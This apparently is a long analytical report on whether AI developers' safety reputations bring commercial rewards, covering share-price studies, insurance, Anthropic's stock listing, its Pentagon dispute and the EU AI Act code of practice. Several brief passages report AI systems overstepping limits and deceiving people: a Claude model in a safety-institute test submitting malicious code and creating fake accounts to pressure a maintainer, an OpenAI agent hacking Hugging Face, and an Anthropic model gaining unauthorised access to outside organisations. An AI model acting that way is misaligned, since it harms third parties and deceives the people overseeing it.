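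The usual test doesn't account for the extra volatility that bad news causes in share prices, which makes a fall of this size more likely to happen by chance. It also treats each attack as independent evidence, even though the shares of similar firms tend to move together, so fifty attacks on similar firms provide less evidence than fifty unrelated events. When Celeny and colleagues corrected for both problems, the average loss was no longer statistically distinguishable from zero.

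Some losses remained. Data breaches cost firms an average of 1.3%, and attacks on healthcare firms cost 5.21%. Ransomware, which locks a company out of its own files, had no significant effect. This resembles the finding of the British study of financial penalties, in which a firm's shares fell only if it had wronged its own customers or investors. Patients have a grievance against a hospital when their records leak, but most customers lose little when ransomware shuts a company down for two days.

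The studies of AI incidents do not report making these corrections, even though AI incidents are similarly clustered because a few large technology companies account for many of them. The average losses they report are therefore just as doubtful until someone reruns the analysis with the corrections. A loss that fails the test may still be real. A three-day window may also be too short, and Celeny and colleagues cite earlier work that found lower sales or deposits after a breach.

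Investors could also reward care before anything goes wrong, by paying more for the shares of careful companies. Ceccarelli and Wang (2026), in *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, looked for this in the two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. They measured care with ratings of firms' environmental, social and governance (ESG) conduct, and excluded technology firms to study companies that use AI rather than build it. Shares of low-rated firms did 4 percentage points worse than those of high-rated firms. The gap was wider among firms more exposed to AI. Ratings for data privacy and security mattered most.

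Ceccarelli and Wang interpret this as investors wanting more compensation for risk. Analysts did not lower their profit forecasts for the badly rated firms, but options that pay out if those firms' shares crash became more expensive. If investors demand a higher return to hold a careless company's shares, that company pays more to raise money. A careful firm would then have a small financial advantage every year, even if no accident happened.

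Later returns complicate this reading. Among firms with high exposure to AI, an investor who bought the worst-rated shares and bet against the best-rated ones would have gained about 55% in 2023 and 2024. Ceccarelli and Wang interpret the gain as compensation for bearing risk. But the initial drop in the shares was about 4 points, which would compensate investors with about 2 extra points a year for two years, far less than 55%. Probably the badly rated firms also did better than investors expected for reasons that had little to do with safety.

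Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, used 7,787 Wall Street Journal articles from 2016 to 2025 to test whether shares that move with news about a type of AI risk earn different returns. Of the four types of risk with enough distinct coverage to test, only misinformation had a reliable effect. News about misinformation peaked around events such as the passage of the EU's AI Act, so Shen suggests that investors were responding to clearer policy. Shen could not test failures of AI systems because they did not form a usable news series, but expected them to have little effect because one company's accident matters little to investors who hold shares in many companies.

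Honest disclosure may help a firm more than its ratings do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a finding that share prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed that kind of risk. The more likely explanation is that investors had already marked the shares down, in which case the warning changes the timing of the loss but not its size. Investors may instead be forgiving firms that warn them.

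Most companies warn about only some of the harms their AI can cause. Allmendinger and colleagues compared 1,901 incidents with the risk sections of company filings made before and after them. Companies named the relevant type of risk in these filings for 67% of system failures but only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation. Companies themselves reported fewer than 2% of the incidents. Tesla had named the type of risk in advance for 93% of its incidents, mostly accidents involving driver assistance, while Meta had done so for 41%.

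This research provides little evidence about frontier developers. Allmendinger and colleagues had to leave out OpenAI because it does not file with the American securities regulator, although it is linked to more incidents than any company in their sample except Alphabet. Anthropic had no share price to study before November 2026. Alphabet is so large that an embarrassing answer from Gemini would barely affect its share price.

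### Grok's images and Claude's attack

In the first weeks of 2026, users of X, Elon Musk's social network, got xAI's chatbot Grok to turn photographs of real women, and in some cases children, into sexualised images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok in January. Britain's online safety regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation, and the European Commission and California's attorney general then did the same. X first limited image generation to paying subscribers and then stopped Grok from undressing real people in pictures.

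The scandal did little immediate commercial damage. Both countries restored access within about three weeks, after X promised better safeguards. While the scandal was growing, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, and in February SpaceX bought the company at a reported value of $250 billion. Hegseth said in January that the Pentagon would put Grok on its networks, a month before he threatened Anthropic's contracts.

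The victims were mostly people whose photographs others had altered, so Grok's paying users had no complaint about what they had bought. Only governments could impose penalties. The investigations exposed X to far larger losses than the blocks did, because Ofcom can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and the Commission up to 6%, as Allmendinger and colleagues point out. xAI also had little safety reputation to lose, like the firm in the first row of the table on trust, although it fell in the Future of Life Institute's ranking that summer.

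Anthropic had much more to lose in July, when Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The model submitted malicious code and created fake accounts to put pressure on the project's maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), no harm resulted. In its own assessment, published in October, Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty".

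Anthropic suffered no obvious commercial harm. It went ahead with its stock market listing in November, and its prospectus had already warned investors about the risks of its models. The harsher consequences came from safety researchers. METR's critical review of Anthropic's risk report appeared in the same month as the two accounts, and the incident made METR's doubts easier to believe.

The incident does not clearly show that Anthropic's reputation protected it, because nobody was hurt and the testers had switched off the cyber safeguards that ordinary customers get. A developer that lets government testers examine its models will also have more embarrassing incidents discovered than one that does not, so such a discovery is weak evidence of carelessness. In the calculation above, a careless firm had five times as many accidents as a careful one. For incidents found through invited tests,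 the ratio may be close to one, and trust then hardly changes. In that case the protection comes from inviting testers, which a firm with no reputation could also do.

### Whether insurers reward care

Insurers could reward safety before any accident happens, by charging careful firms less or refusing to cover careless ones. They do this in other dangerous industries. The mutual company that insures American nuclear plants bases its premiums partly on ratings by the industry's own safety institute, so the owner of a badly run plant pays more every year, whether or not the public hears about the problems.

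Driverless cars are the part of AI where insurers could soonest charge safer firms less, because they have frequent small accidents that an insurer can count. Swiss Re, a reinsurer, worked with Waymo on a 2024 study of liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 9 property damage claims, against 78 expected from human drivers over the same distance, and 2 injury claims, against 26 expected. An insurer with figures like these can lower a careful operator's premiums and still make money. Waymo had an interest in a good result, but insurance claims are harder for a company to skew than crash counts that use its own definition of a crash.

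Insurers have nothing comparable for large language models. The worst losses have not happened yet, and when one does it may hit thousands of policyholders at once, because they all use the same few models. Many insurers have responded by withdrawing coverage. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators to let them exclude AI-related claims from policies. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026. An exclusion applies equally to a company that tests its chatbot for months and one that never tests it, so it gives neither a reason to take more care.

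Frontier AI developers have also had difficulty getting enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy put the figure much lower. Either amount was far less than the claims OpenAI might face. Both OpenAI and Anthropic had considered using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

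Some specialist insurers reward good safety practice, mainly by agreeing to offer cover. Armilla, a Canadian start-up, launched a policy with Lloyd's of London insurers in 2025 that pays out when an AI product performs worse than it did at the start. For example, the buyer can claim if a chatbot that gave correct answers 95% of the time slips to 85%. Armilla assesses the model before agreeing to cover it, and its underwriters said they would turn some applicants away. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, sells insurance for AI agents together with audits against its own standard.

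These policies mostly protect businesses from ordinary mistakes by the AI they use. A bank may prefer a model that its insurer will cover, which would bring the developer some sales, but the underwriter checks whether the model gives wrong answers to the bank's customers. It has no reason to check whether the model would help a stranger make a weapon, because the bank's policy would never have to pay for that.

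## Anthropic: what a safety reputation has brought in and what it has cost

Anthropic is the best available test of whether being careful about safety is good for business. It has marketed itself on safety since its founders left OpenAI, and it published its accounts in October 2026. One company can't settle the question, because there is no otherwise identical company that kept quiet about safety to compare it with. But at several points Anthropic's safety record, the quality of its models and its sales moved in different directions, and those episodes are more informative than the totals in its accounts.

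### Growth and the listing

Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, the year it released Claude. In the first nine months of 2026 it was $33 billion, about thirteen times the revenue for the same months of 2025. These figures come from Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026), a Barron's article. Private investors valued the company at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $380 billion in February 2026 and $965 billion in May 2026, according to CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO* (2026).

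Most of Anthropic's growth came from existing customers. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports a net revenue retention rate of about 900%, which means that a group of customers who spent $100 on Claude a year earlier now spends about $900, after counting those who cut back or left. Total revenue grew about thirteenfold over a similar period, so existing customers probably supplied around two-thirds of it. They had used Claude for months and knew how often it made mistakes, but using it could not show them how hard Anthropic had looked for dangerous abilities.

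Five customers supplied a quarter of Anthropic's nine-month revenue, according to newmoney's *Οι 240.000 λέξεις της Anthropic που τρομάζουν τους επενδυτές*, a Greek report on the prospectus. Two customers, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, account for about a fifth, according to The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026). If that is right, neither seems to have been looking for a careful supplier. SpaceX owns xAI, which got a failing grade in the Future of Life Institute's safety index, and Microsoft limited its staff's use of Fable 5 because of a safety rule Anthropic had adopted.

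Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19. It sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and they closed the first day at $97.17. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) puts the total raised at more than $107 billion, including $26 billion from private sales to companies such as Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

If investors expected a safety reputation to protect future profits, they should pay more for a dollar of Anthropic's revenue than for a dollar of a less trusted rival's. There is little sign that they did. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) puts Anthropic's value at the first day's close at about $1.8 trillion, including shares promised to employees. That is 26 to 27 times its annualised third-quarter revenue. OpenAI was seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion on annualised revenue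 of $50 billion, or 25 times. The comparison is rough, since OpenAI's valuation is the one it asked for and the two firms may count revenue differently. Expected growth affects such ratios most, so it could hide a modest premium for safety.

*Anthropic's blockbuster debut tests Wall Street's faith in AI boom* (2026) cites an estimate that index funds would take up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. These funds must buy whatever joins the index they track, so their purchases are not a judgment of Anthropic's safety.

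### Safer models or better ones

Amodei attributes the growth to businesses' demand for models they can control and understand. This is difficult to test because control also makes a model more useful. A coding agent that keeps to its task is both safer and more useful than one that strays into other systems, and the company's accounts don't show which of these led a customer to buy it. The explanation would be weaker, however, if customers simply chose the most capable model regardless of how careful its developer was.

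Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's sales depend on the quality of its models. Most of its revenue in 2025 came from companies that built Claude into their own products, and Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025) concluded that the company would succeed or fail on the strength of its technology. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old.

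The second figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because a bank that chose Anthropic for its safety record would also move to the newest Claude, and its spending would then count towards the 80%. The figure does show that customers soon stop paying for old models, so a developer can't rely on a good reputation for long if its product is ageing.

The third quarter of 2026 is a better test, because Anthropic's models slipped while its safety reputation held. Quarterly growth fell from 145% to 45%, or to 47% according to a later figure in Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026). thezvi, who read the prospectus closely, blames a period of weaker models. Users disliked three successive versions of Opus, one of Anthropic's main models, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra impressed them. OpenAI told investors that its growth had sped up after Astra. Yet that summer the Future of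 Life Institute again gave Anthropic its highest overall grade.

Anthropic's revenue growth slowed less than the percentages suggest. The published totals imply revenue of roughly $4.7 billion, $11.5 billion and $17 billion in the first three quarters. Quarterly revenue therefore rose by about $6.8 billion in the second quarter and $5.4 billion in the third, an increase about a fifth smaller.

Prices changed as well as model quality. OpenAI cut its prices to a fifth of their earlier level in July, and Anthropic followed in September with a 20% cut to Opus. thezvi also lists the data-retention rule on Fable among the causes of the slump and mentions claims that people use less AI in the summer. Anthropic adopted that rule for safety, so part of the slump came from its caution.

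The opposite has also happened, with safety ratings falling while sales rose. SaferAI, an organisation that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 in October 2024 because a new version of its safety framework had replaced measurable thresholds with vaguer ones. It cut the score again, to 1.7, a year later. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, a newsletter essay, points out that the company's value rose by more than $900 billion after the first cut. Few customers are likely to have heard of the score. Those who had might still have thought Anthropic more careful than its rivals, which matters more than the score itself to buyers choosing between suppliers.

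Prices offer some support for Amodei. Vercel, a platform on which software developers can choose among many companies' models, reported that open models handled more than half of its text traffic in August, but Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Anthropic's share of the traffic must have been under half, so developers paid it at least about twice as much for the same amount of text as they paid other companies on average. They may have paid extra for Claude's coding ability, though, since most of them were writing software and Claude is known for writing good code.

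An experiment could separate the effect of Anthropic's safety reputation from other reasons businesses choose Claude. Researchers could ask business buyers to try several models without knowing which is which and pick one, then let them choose again once they know the names. If 40% picked Claude blind and 50% picked it by name, the ten-point difference would be the effect of the name, including its reputation for good code. If the researchers also showed half of the buyers each developer's safety grades, any further change in that half would measure the effect of the grades alone.

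Anthropic could also use its own records to test whether a safety reputation keeps customers loyal. Hospitals, banks and law firms have more to fear from a careless supplier than software start-ups do. If the reputation matters, they should have cut back less than the start-ups did when the models slipped. The comparison would have to leave out Fable, because the retention rule kept many regulated firms away from it.

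Outsiders could do something similar with daily spending on a platform like Vercel, where changing supplier takes little work. They could compare how spending on Claude changed when OpenAI released Astra with how it changed when METR published its critical review of Anthropic's risk report. Fourth-quarter data will be less useful. thezvi expects growth to recover because Opus 5.5 is the best model on sale, but Anthropic also relaxed the retention rule shortly before the quarter began, so either could explain a recovery.

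### The Pentagon dispute

Anthropic's reputation both won and lost it customers within a few days during its dispute with the Pentagon. Early in 2026 the company asked the US government for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions. At the end of February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon said it would declare the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI took over the contract.

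Consumers reacted at once. Sensor Tower, which estimates app use, found that American uninstalls of ChatGPT rose 295% in a single day, and Claude took first place in the app stores of the United States and Germany. That is nearly four times as many uninstalls as the day before, but from a low base, since few people delete an app on an ordinary day. The German result is harder to explain, because the surveillance that Anthropic had refused was of Americans. Germans may have liked to see an American company stand up to its government.

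It is less clear whether the gain lasted. An app's place in the charts depends on how fast people are downloading it, so it falls when downloads slow, even if every new user stays. Zou's June survey suggests that the wider public had not changed its mind, since people who didn't use Claude still trusted it less than ChatGPT.

A short burst of downloads could still be worth a lot to Anthropic. The New Republic reports that in its prospectus the company calls individual users a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude persuade their employers to buy it. Revenue grew by 145% in the quarter after the dispute, but the protest downloads can explain only a little of that. Growth on that scale needs large contracts with businesses, and Anthropic also first let outside partners use its Mythos models in the same quarter.

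The public was rewarding Anthropic for limiting how its models could be used, not for its technical safety work, which played no part in the dispute. A refusal is easy to understand, and this one had a powerful opponent and a rival who agreed to what Anthropic had refused. A test of what a model knows about pathogens doesn't make that kind of story. Other careful firms can't count on a similar opportunity, and those that get one may not like the consequences.

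In March Anthropic sued over two designations the government had made under different laws. On August 27, the date given in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, a federal court in California found that one of them was unlawful retaliation for the company's speech. On September 25 a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. On October 13 Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported that month. The appeals court's ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

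The appeals court's reasoning should worry any developer that markets itself as careful. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. But a developer needs that ability to block misuse or withdraw a model that misbehaves. Some customers will see this control as protection, but an army may worry that the supplier could interfere with its equipment.

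The direct loss was small. Government contracts bring in less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue, according to *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*, a Reuters story in Mint. That is less than $330 million of its sales in the first nine months of 2026. Anthropic is more worried about its commercial customers and partners. It warned in its prospectus that the government's attitude could damage those relationships, and it mentioned the export restrictions that took its newest models off the market for a time in June. Companies that supply the Pentagon have a reason to avoid a vendor that the Pentagon has labelled a risk. Anthropic's revenue has grown too fast for any such losses to be visible in the totals.

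### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic is legally accountable for its prospectus, so the October filing is a good place to see how much the company actually values its reputation.

According to newmoney, Anthropic's founders present their devotion to the mission as a competitive advantage that attracts talented people. They also warn that drifting from the mission, whether because of competition, departures or fast growth, could damage the culture they credit with the company's success.

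thezvi nevertheless thinks that the company played down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to pay real costs for safety, in order to sound as much like a normal company as possible. The mission itself is hard to miss. Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) counted 42 uses of the term "Company Purpose", along with an admission that Anthropic can't assure anyone of achieving it. But if the company had expected shareholders to pay for expensive precautions, it would have had every reason to describe them at length.

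Much more of the filing concerns how safety could hurt the company. According to Yeni Şafak, Anthropic warned that its precautions "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do not adopt similar constraints". The Indian Express reports that it had already delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*, quotes another warning, that the company's views on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". By then, Anthropic's principles had already caused friction with the government.

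Enforcing its rules would also cost Anthropic money. Mint reports that Anthropic estimated 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms of service. These probably include other AI developers who train their models on Claude's answers. On nine months' sales, that is $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion, at least five times what governments pay it. A careful firm would want to find these customers and cut them off, but it would lose their revenue, and some would move to a rival with looser enforcement.

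The first of the 88 risks in Anthropic's prospectus is that its models have acted in harmful ways that nobody directed, and may do so again. Morningstar analyst Rolfes argues in *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* that such failures could damage business customers' trust, and expects Anthropic to have more to say on the subject than almost any other AI company because safety is "central to its brand". Trusted carmakers suffered more than others from recalls, and a developer known for safety could likewise suffer more than its rivals from the same accident. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic doubts the whole insurance industry could cover a catastrophic AI accident.

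### Staff and founders

Some data support the hiring advantage. SignalFire, a venture capital firm, reported in its 2025 study of technology workers that 80% of Anthropic's staff were still there two years after joining, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. It also found that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to go the other way.

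A safety reputation may explain part of the gap with OpenAI. It explains little of the two-point gap with DeepMind, which chance or a slightly different sample could produce. Money is the obvious alternative explanation, because Anthropic's shares were rising very fast and staff who leave early may forfeit some of theirs. OpenAI also had more engineers to lose. The figures date from when Anthropic was much smaller than it was by September 2026, when it had about 5,300 employees.

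That month Jacob Coxon, the researcher who had joined for the company's safety reputation, resigned and warned that frontier developers were "gambling with our lives". A colleague then put the chance of human extinction from AI at more than 10%. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* expressed amazement at how the lawyers drafting Anthropic's prospectus would have to deal with these warnings. Anthropic listed two months later, above the planned price range, so the resignation did no lasting damage that investors could see.

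The staff a safety reputation attracts may matter more for the firm's credibility. People who joined because of that reputation will notice a skipped test and may resign publicly over it. Outsiders are then more likely to find out if the firm cuts corners, which makes its promises easier to believe. A firm that was insincere about safety would rather hire people who don't ask questions. Coxon's criticism, which granted that the safety work was sincere, is more useful than praise to outsiders judging the firm.

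Outside shareholders have little influence over any of this. The seven founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most matters. A trust of people with no financial interest in the company chooses a majority of the board, although thezvi notes that the founders and employees together can overrule it. Investors therefore can't easily force Anthropic to drop a precaution to raise profits, or to keep one.

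The founders' incentive to be honest could also weaken. According to Mint, each may sell or give away 98% of the stock they hold at the listing before losing a vote in the controlling share. To their credit, they have made non-binding pledges to give away 80%. But the economic argument for honesty depends on the people in charge having a lot to lose from a scandal, and founders who had parted with nearly all their shares would keep control of the company but lose little if its value collapsed.

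### Is it marketing?

Critics who call Anthropic's safety message marketing can argue that warnings of danger have been good for business, which is a stronger case than simple hypocrisy. A developer that says its product could threaten humanity is also saying that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and customers may notice only the claim about power. The State of AI describes existential risk as an "unusually cheap" subject for Anthropic over five years, because naming the danger set the company apart from its rivals and attracted recruits like Coxon.

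Anthropic's safety message can also excuse almost any expansion. The company holds that it must build powerful AI to make AI safe, which The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models?* calls the central paradox of its pitch to investors. If safety requires a place at the frontier, then a bigger model or another trillion in value counts as safety work. thezvi interprets the core of the business plan as using AI to build better AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. In September Amodei called for the industry to slow down, but by thezvi's reading Anthropic won't do so alone, so the call doesn't constrain the company until everybody else agrees.

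Anthropic's defenders can reply that it has acted on safety as well as talked about it. It gave up Pentagon work, held Mythos back for months, and let METR publish a review that embarrassed it. Critics can answer that the Pentagon work was under 1% of revenue and that refusing it took Claude to the top of the app charts. But when Anthropic refused, the government was threatening to brand it a security risk, and it could not have known that the public would take its side. A company interested only in its image would more likely have signed, as OpenAI did, and announced some safeguards.

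Even if Anthropic's safety promises are marketing, as critics say, they can still restrain the company, because customers who came for safety have more reason to leave after a scandal than customers who came for cheap tokens. This works only for failures that customers notice and care about, which leaves out much of the harm to other people that Anthropic mostly warns about.

The prospectus does not settle whether Anthropic's concern for safety is sincere. Finance professor Jay Ritter told CBS News that long lists of risks are common in such filings. A cynical firm with the same lawyers would have listed extinction too. Decisions that are expensive for a firm and bring it no publicity are better evidence. The delayed training run comes closest, because Anthropic held up a model of the kind it depends on for sales and, as far as the press knew, told nobody outside until it had to file. But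 the delay was over security, so Anthropic may have been protecting its most valuable property from theft only for its own benefit.

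## Selling abroad: when safety practice opens foreign markets

A bank in Frankfurt that wants to use an American AI model knows less about the developer than a bank in New York does. It would find the developer harder to sue, and its regulator may impose rules that the developer's home country lacks. A developer that is careful at home could gain an advantage abroad in three ways. Its model may already meet the strictest rules it will face anywhere, so the developer can sell one version in every country. The developer may hold a certificate that foreign buyers recognise. Or a foreign regulator may accept tests the model has already passed, so the developer doesn't have to repeat them.

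### One version for every market

When a large market adopts strict rules, foreign companies that sell there sometimes follow them everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the Brussels effect because the European Union has often been the strict market. In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) used the European Commission's draft of what became the EU's AI Act to work out when the effect should occur in AI.

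In their account, a company first decides whether selling in Europe is worth the cost of complying with its rules. If it stays, it can sell the European version everywhere or keep a laxer one for other countries. Selling one version saves the cost of building and maintaining a second, but the European version may cost more to run, and customers elsewhere may like it less.

Suppose a developer sells $10 billion a year outside Europe and keeps half of each extra dollar of sales as profit. Training, testing and supporting a second, laxer version for those markets would cost $200 million a year. Using the European version everywhere would add $100 million a year to running costs. If its stricter safeguards also drove away 1% of sales outside Europe, the developer would lose another $50 million in profit, for a total of $150 million, and one version would still be cheaper. If they drove away 3%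 of sales, the total would be $250 million, and two versions would be cheaper.

If customers outside Europe see compliance with European rules as a sign of quality, they buy more of the European version, and a firm can easily justify selling that version everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung expected this in some markets. The label experiments, in which people were more willing to use a product labelled "trustworthy AI", give this view some support.

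A second version of a model costs more to make when a rule applies earlier in development. A developer can switch off a disclaimer, or a filter added to a finished model, country by country for almost nothing, but a rule about training data might force it to train a second model. Siegmann and Anderljung call this "early forking" and consider it one of the main reasons a company would sell a single version. By that reasoning, European rules should spread further when they concern how a developer trains a model than when they concern filters.

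The evidence from earlier European laws is encouraging but mixed. After the EU's data protection law took effect in 2018, 58% of popular websites gave American users both the right to delete their data and the right to take it elsewhere. European rules on chemicals also spread widely because multinationals dominate that industry, but rules on metals did not, because most metal companies sell within one region. General-purpose AI looks more like chemicals. Siegmann and Anderljung put Europe's share of the world AI market at 15% or more, which is a lot for a developer to give up. They thought a Brussels effect was likely for some general-purpose models, but expected less effect on Chinese companies, most of which sold mainly at home or already kept separate products for foreigners.

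Some companies give up part of the market. In 2024 Meta withheld its image-and-text Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation. Developers that could meet the rules at little extra cost had one fewer competitor there.

### What a certificate is worth to a stranger

The best evidence on certificates and trade comes from environmental management. ISO 14001, which the International Organization for Standardization launched in 1996, is a voluntary standard for how an organisation manages its effect on the environment. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, it covers procedures. A certified factory must have a system for controlling its pollution, but the standard does not limit the factory's emissions. By the end of 2009, more than 220,000 facilities in over 150 countries had the certificate.

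In *Racing to the Bottom?*, Prakash and Potoski (2006) studied 108 countries over seven years and found that trade encouraged firms to certify under ISO 14001, an environmental management standard, if their country's main export markets had already adopted it. Critics of globalisation had expected trade to discourage certification, since it costs money and exporters compete on price. But exporters to those markets had customers who knew the certificate and might ask for it. Ford and General Motors, for example, told their suppliers in 1999 to get certified within a few years. By the same logic, trade with countries where customers don't know the certificate gives firms no such incentive.

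How well the exporter's own country regulates also matters. *Signaling Environmental Stewardship in the Shadow of Weak Governance* (2013) proposed that firms use the certificate to reassure foreign customers and investors only when their own government regulates badly. A Danish factory, for example, gains little from a certificate if buyers already trust Danish inspectors. In data on 129 countries from 1997 to 2009, pressure from export markets and foreign investors led firms to get certified.

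Both studies count certificates, so they show only that exporters expected a reward. Potoski and Prakash looked at exports directly in *Information Asymmetries as Trade Barriers* (2009), which concerns ISO 9000, a similar standard for quality management. Across 140 countries between 1994 and 2004, more certificates went with more exports, particularly from developing countries, whose firms were least familiar to foreign buyers. Part of that link may run the other way, because successful exporters can more easily pay for an auditor.

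Firms may also copy their neighbours. In *The Global Diffusion of Environmental Clubs*, Holtmaat, Adolph and Prakash found that a country's chemical industry was more likely to join Responsible Care, the industry's voluntary safety and environmental programme, if countries within about 500 miles had joined. Neighbouring countries trade heavily with each other, so imitation can look like pressure from customers. Within the chemical industry alone, trade does not significantly explain which countries' firms adopted such standards.

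Compulsory rules seem to affect exports less favourably than voluntary certificates do. Ederington, Paraschiv and Zanardi (2018), in *The Short and Long-Run Effects of International Environmental Agreements on Trade*, found that ratifying an environmental treaty slightly reduced the exports of a country's typical manufacturing industry, while exports shifted towards cleaner goods. A treaty imposes costs on every firm in the country, including those whose customers don't care about the environment, whereas a firm can skip a certificate if it doesn't expect to gain from it.

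If AI follows the same pattern, ISO/IEC 42001 should help most when a developer comes from a country whose rules foreigners don't trust and sells to countries where buyers ask for the certificate. That describes an American or Chinese developer selling to European companies better than it describes Mistral, which is French and already under the EU's rules. But buyers who asked for the environmental certificate wanted to know whether a factory managed its pollution, which the certificate covered. Foreign buyers of AI often have concerns that an audit of management procedures cannot settle, such as who can read their data.

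### Tests that count in another country

Since 1981, members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, have accepted one another's safety data on chemicals. If a laboratory tests a pesticide using agreed methods and working standards, regulators in the other countries cannot require the company to repeat the test, though each still decides for itself whether to allow the pesticide. The OECD has estimated the savings at more than €300 million a year.

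This works because the countries agreed on test methods and inspect the laboratories. AI has no agreed methods, since evaluators replace their tests within months as models become too capable for them, and no government body inspects the evaluators. A French regulator who receives a favourable report on a model from an American non-profit therefore has to judge the non-profit as well as the model.

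etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the European Commission does not want to rely only on what developers tell it, and is setting up secure environments to examine the most advanced models itself. It is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. Earlier tests may still save a developer some money, because a developer that has already let METR or a government institute test its models has the records, staff and secure access that another examiner will ask for.

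### The European code of practice

Since August 2, 2025, the AI Act has required all developers of general-purpose models to document their models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, for example from biological weapons or from losing control of the model. Independent experts wrote a voluntary code that companies can follow to show they comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security.

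The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories in September 2026, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The list opened with about 26, according to Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025). xAI signed only the safety chapter and called the copyright provisions an overreach. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went beyond the law and left developers in legal doubt. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba are not on the list either.

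Signing the code mainly makes it easier to deal with the regulator. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, its AI Office focuses on checking that signatories follow the code. Developers that have not signed must prove compliance in their own way, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's point by point, and can expect more requests for information and for access to their models. During the first year, the Commission treated signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith.

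Signatories also hear early how officials interpret the rules. A task force of signatories and the AI Office met in July 2026 and discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer accept a danger because other models already pose it. *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle* reports that the AI Office says developers may use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances and with strict evidence. This could matter to Anthropic, which loosened its framework on similar grounds in February.

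A signature is weak evidence that a developer is careful. xAI signed the code's safety chapter and Mistral signed the whole code, yet both failed the Future of Life Institute's safety index in the summer of 2026. Signatories can withdraw at any time and have the same legal duties as companies that never sign, so a careless developer can sign almost as easily as a careful one.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose AI models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). For Anthropic, 3% of its sales in the first nine months of 2026 alone would be about $1 billion. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal, so a developer could lose access to the EU market.

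The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, one set of questions went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models in use. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Chinese companies were among the recipients, so a foreign developer cannot avoid the questions by staying off the list of signatories.

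In October Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, named OpenAI and Anthropic, both of which had signed, as recipients of the safety questions. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the AI Office had judged the documents they disclosed voluntarily to be insufficient. It wanted to know more about the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face and about an Anthropic model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by late November the Commission was also asking how many incidents there had been, whom in the EU they had affected, and what the companies had changed.

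The Commission had something to ask about because of this openness. A developer that hides its incidents may get fewer questions for a while. Uuk describes an open letter complaining that the strictest duties still depend on what developers declare about themselves. In the earlier calculation, the chance of detection stays low for a firm that keeps quiet, so the new fines deter it less than the maximum fine suggests.

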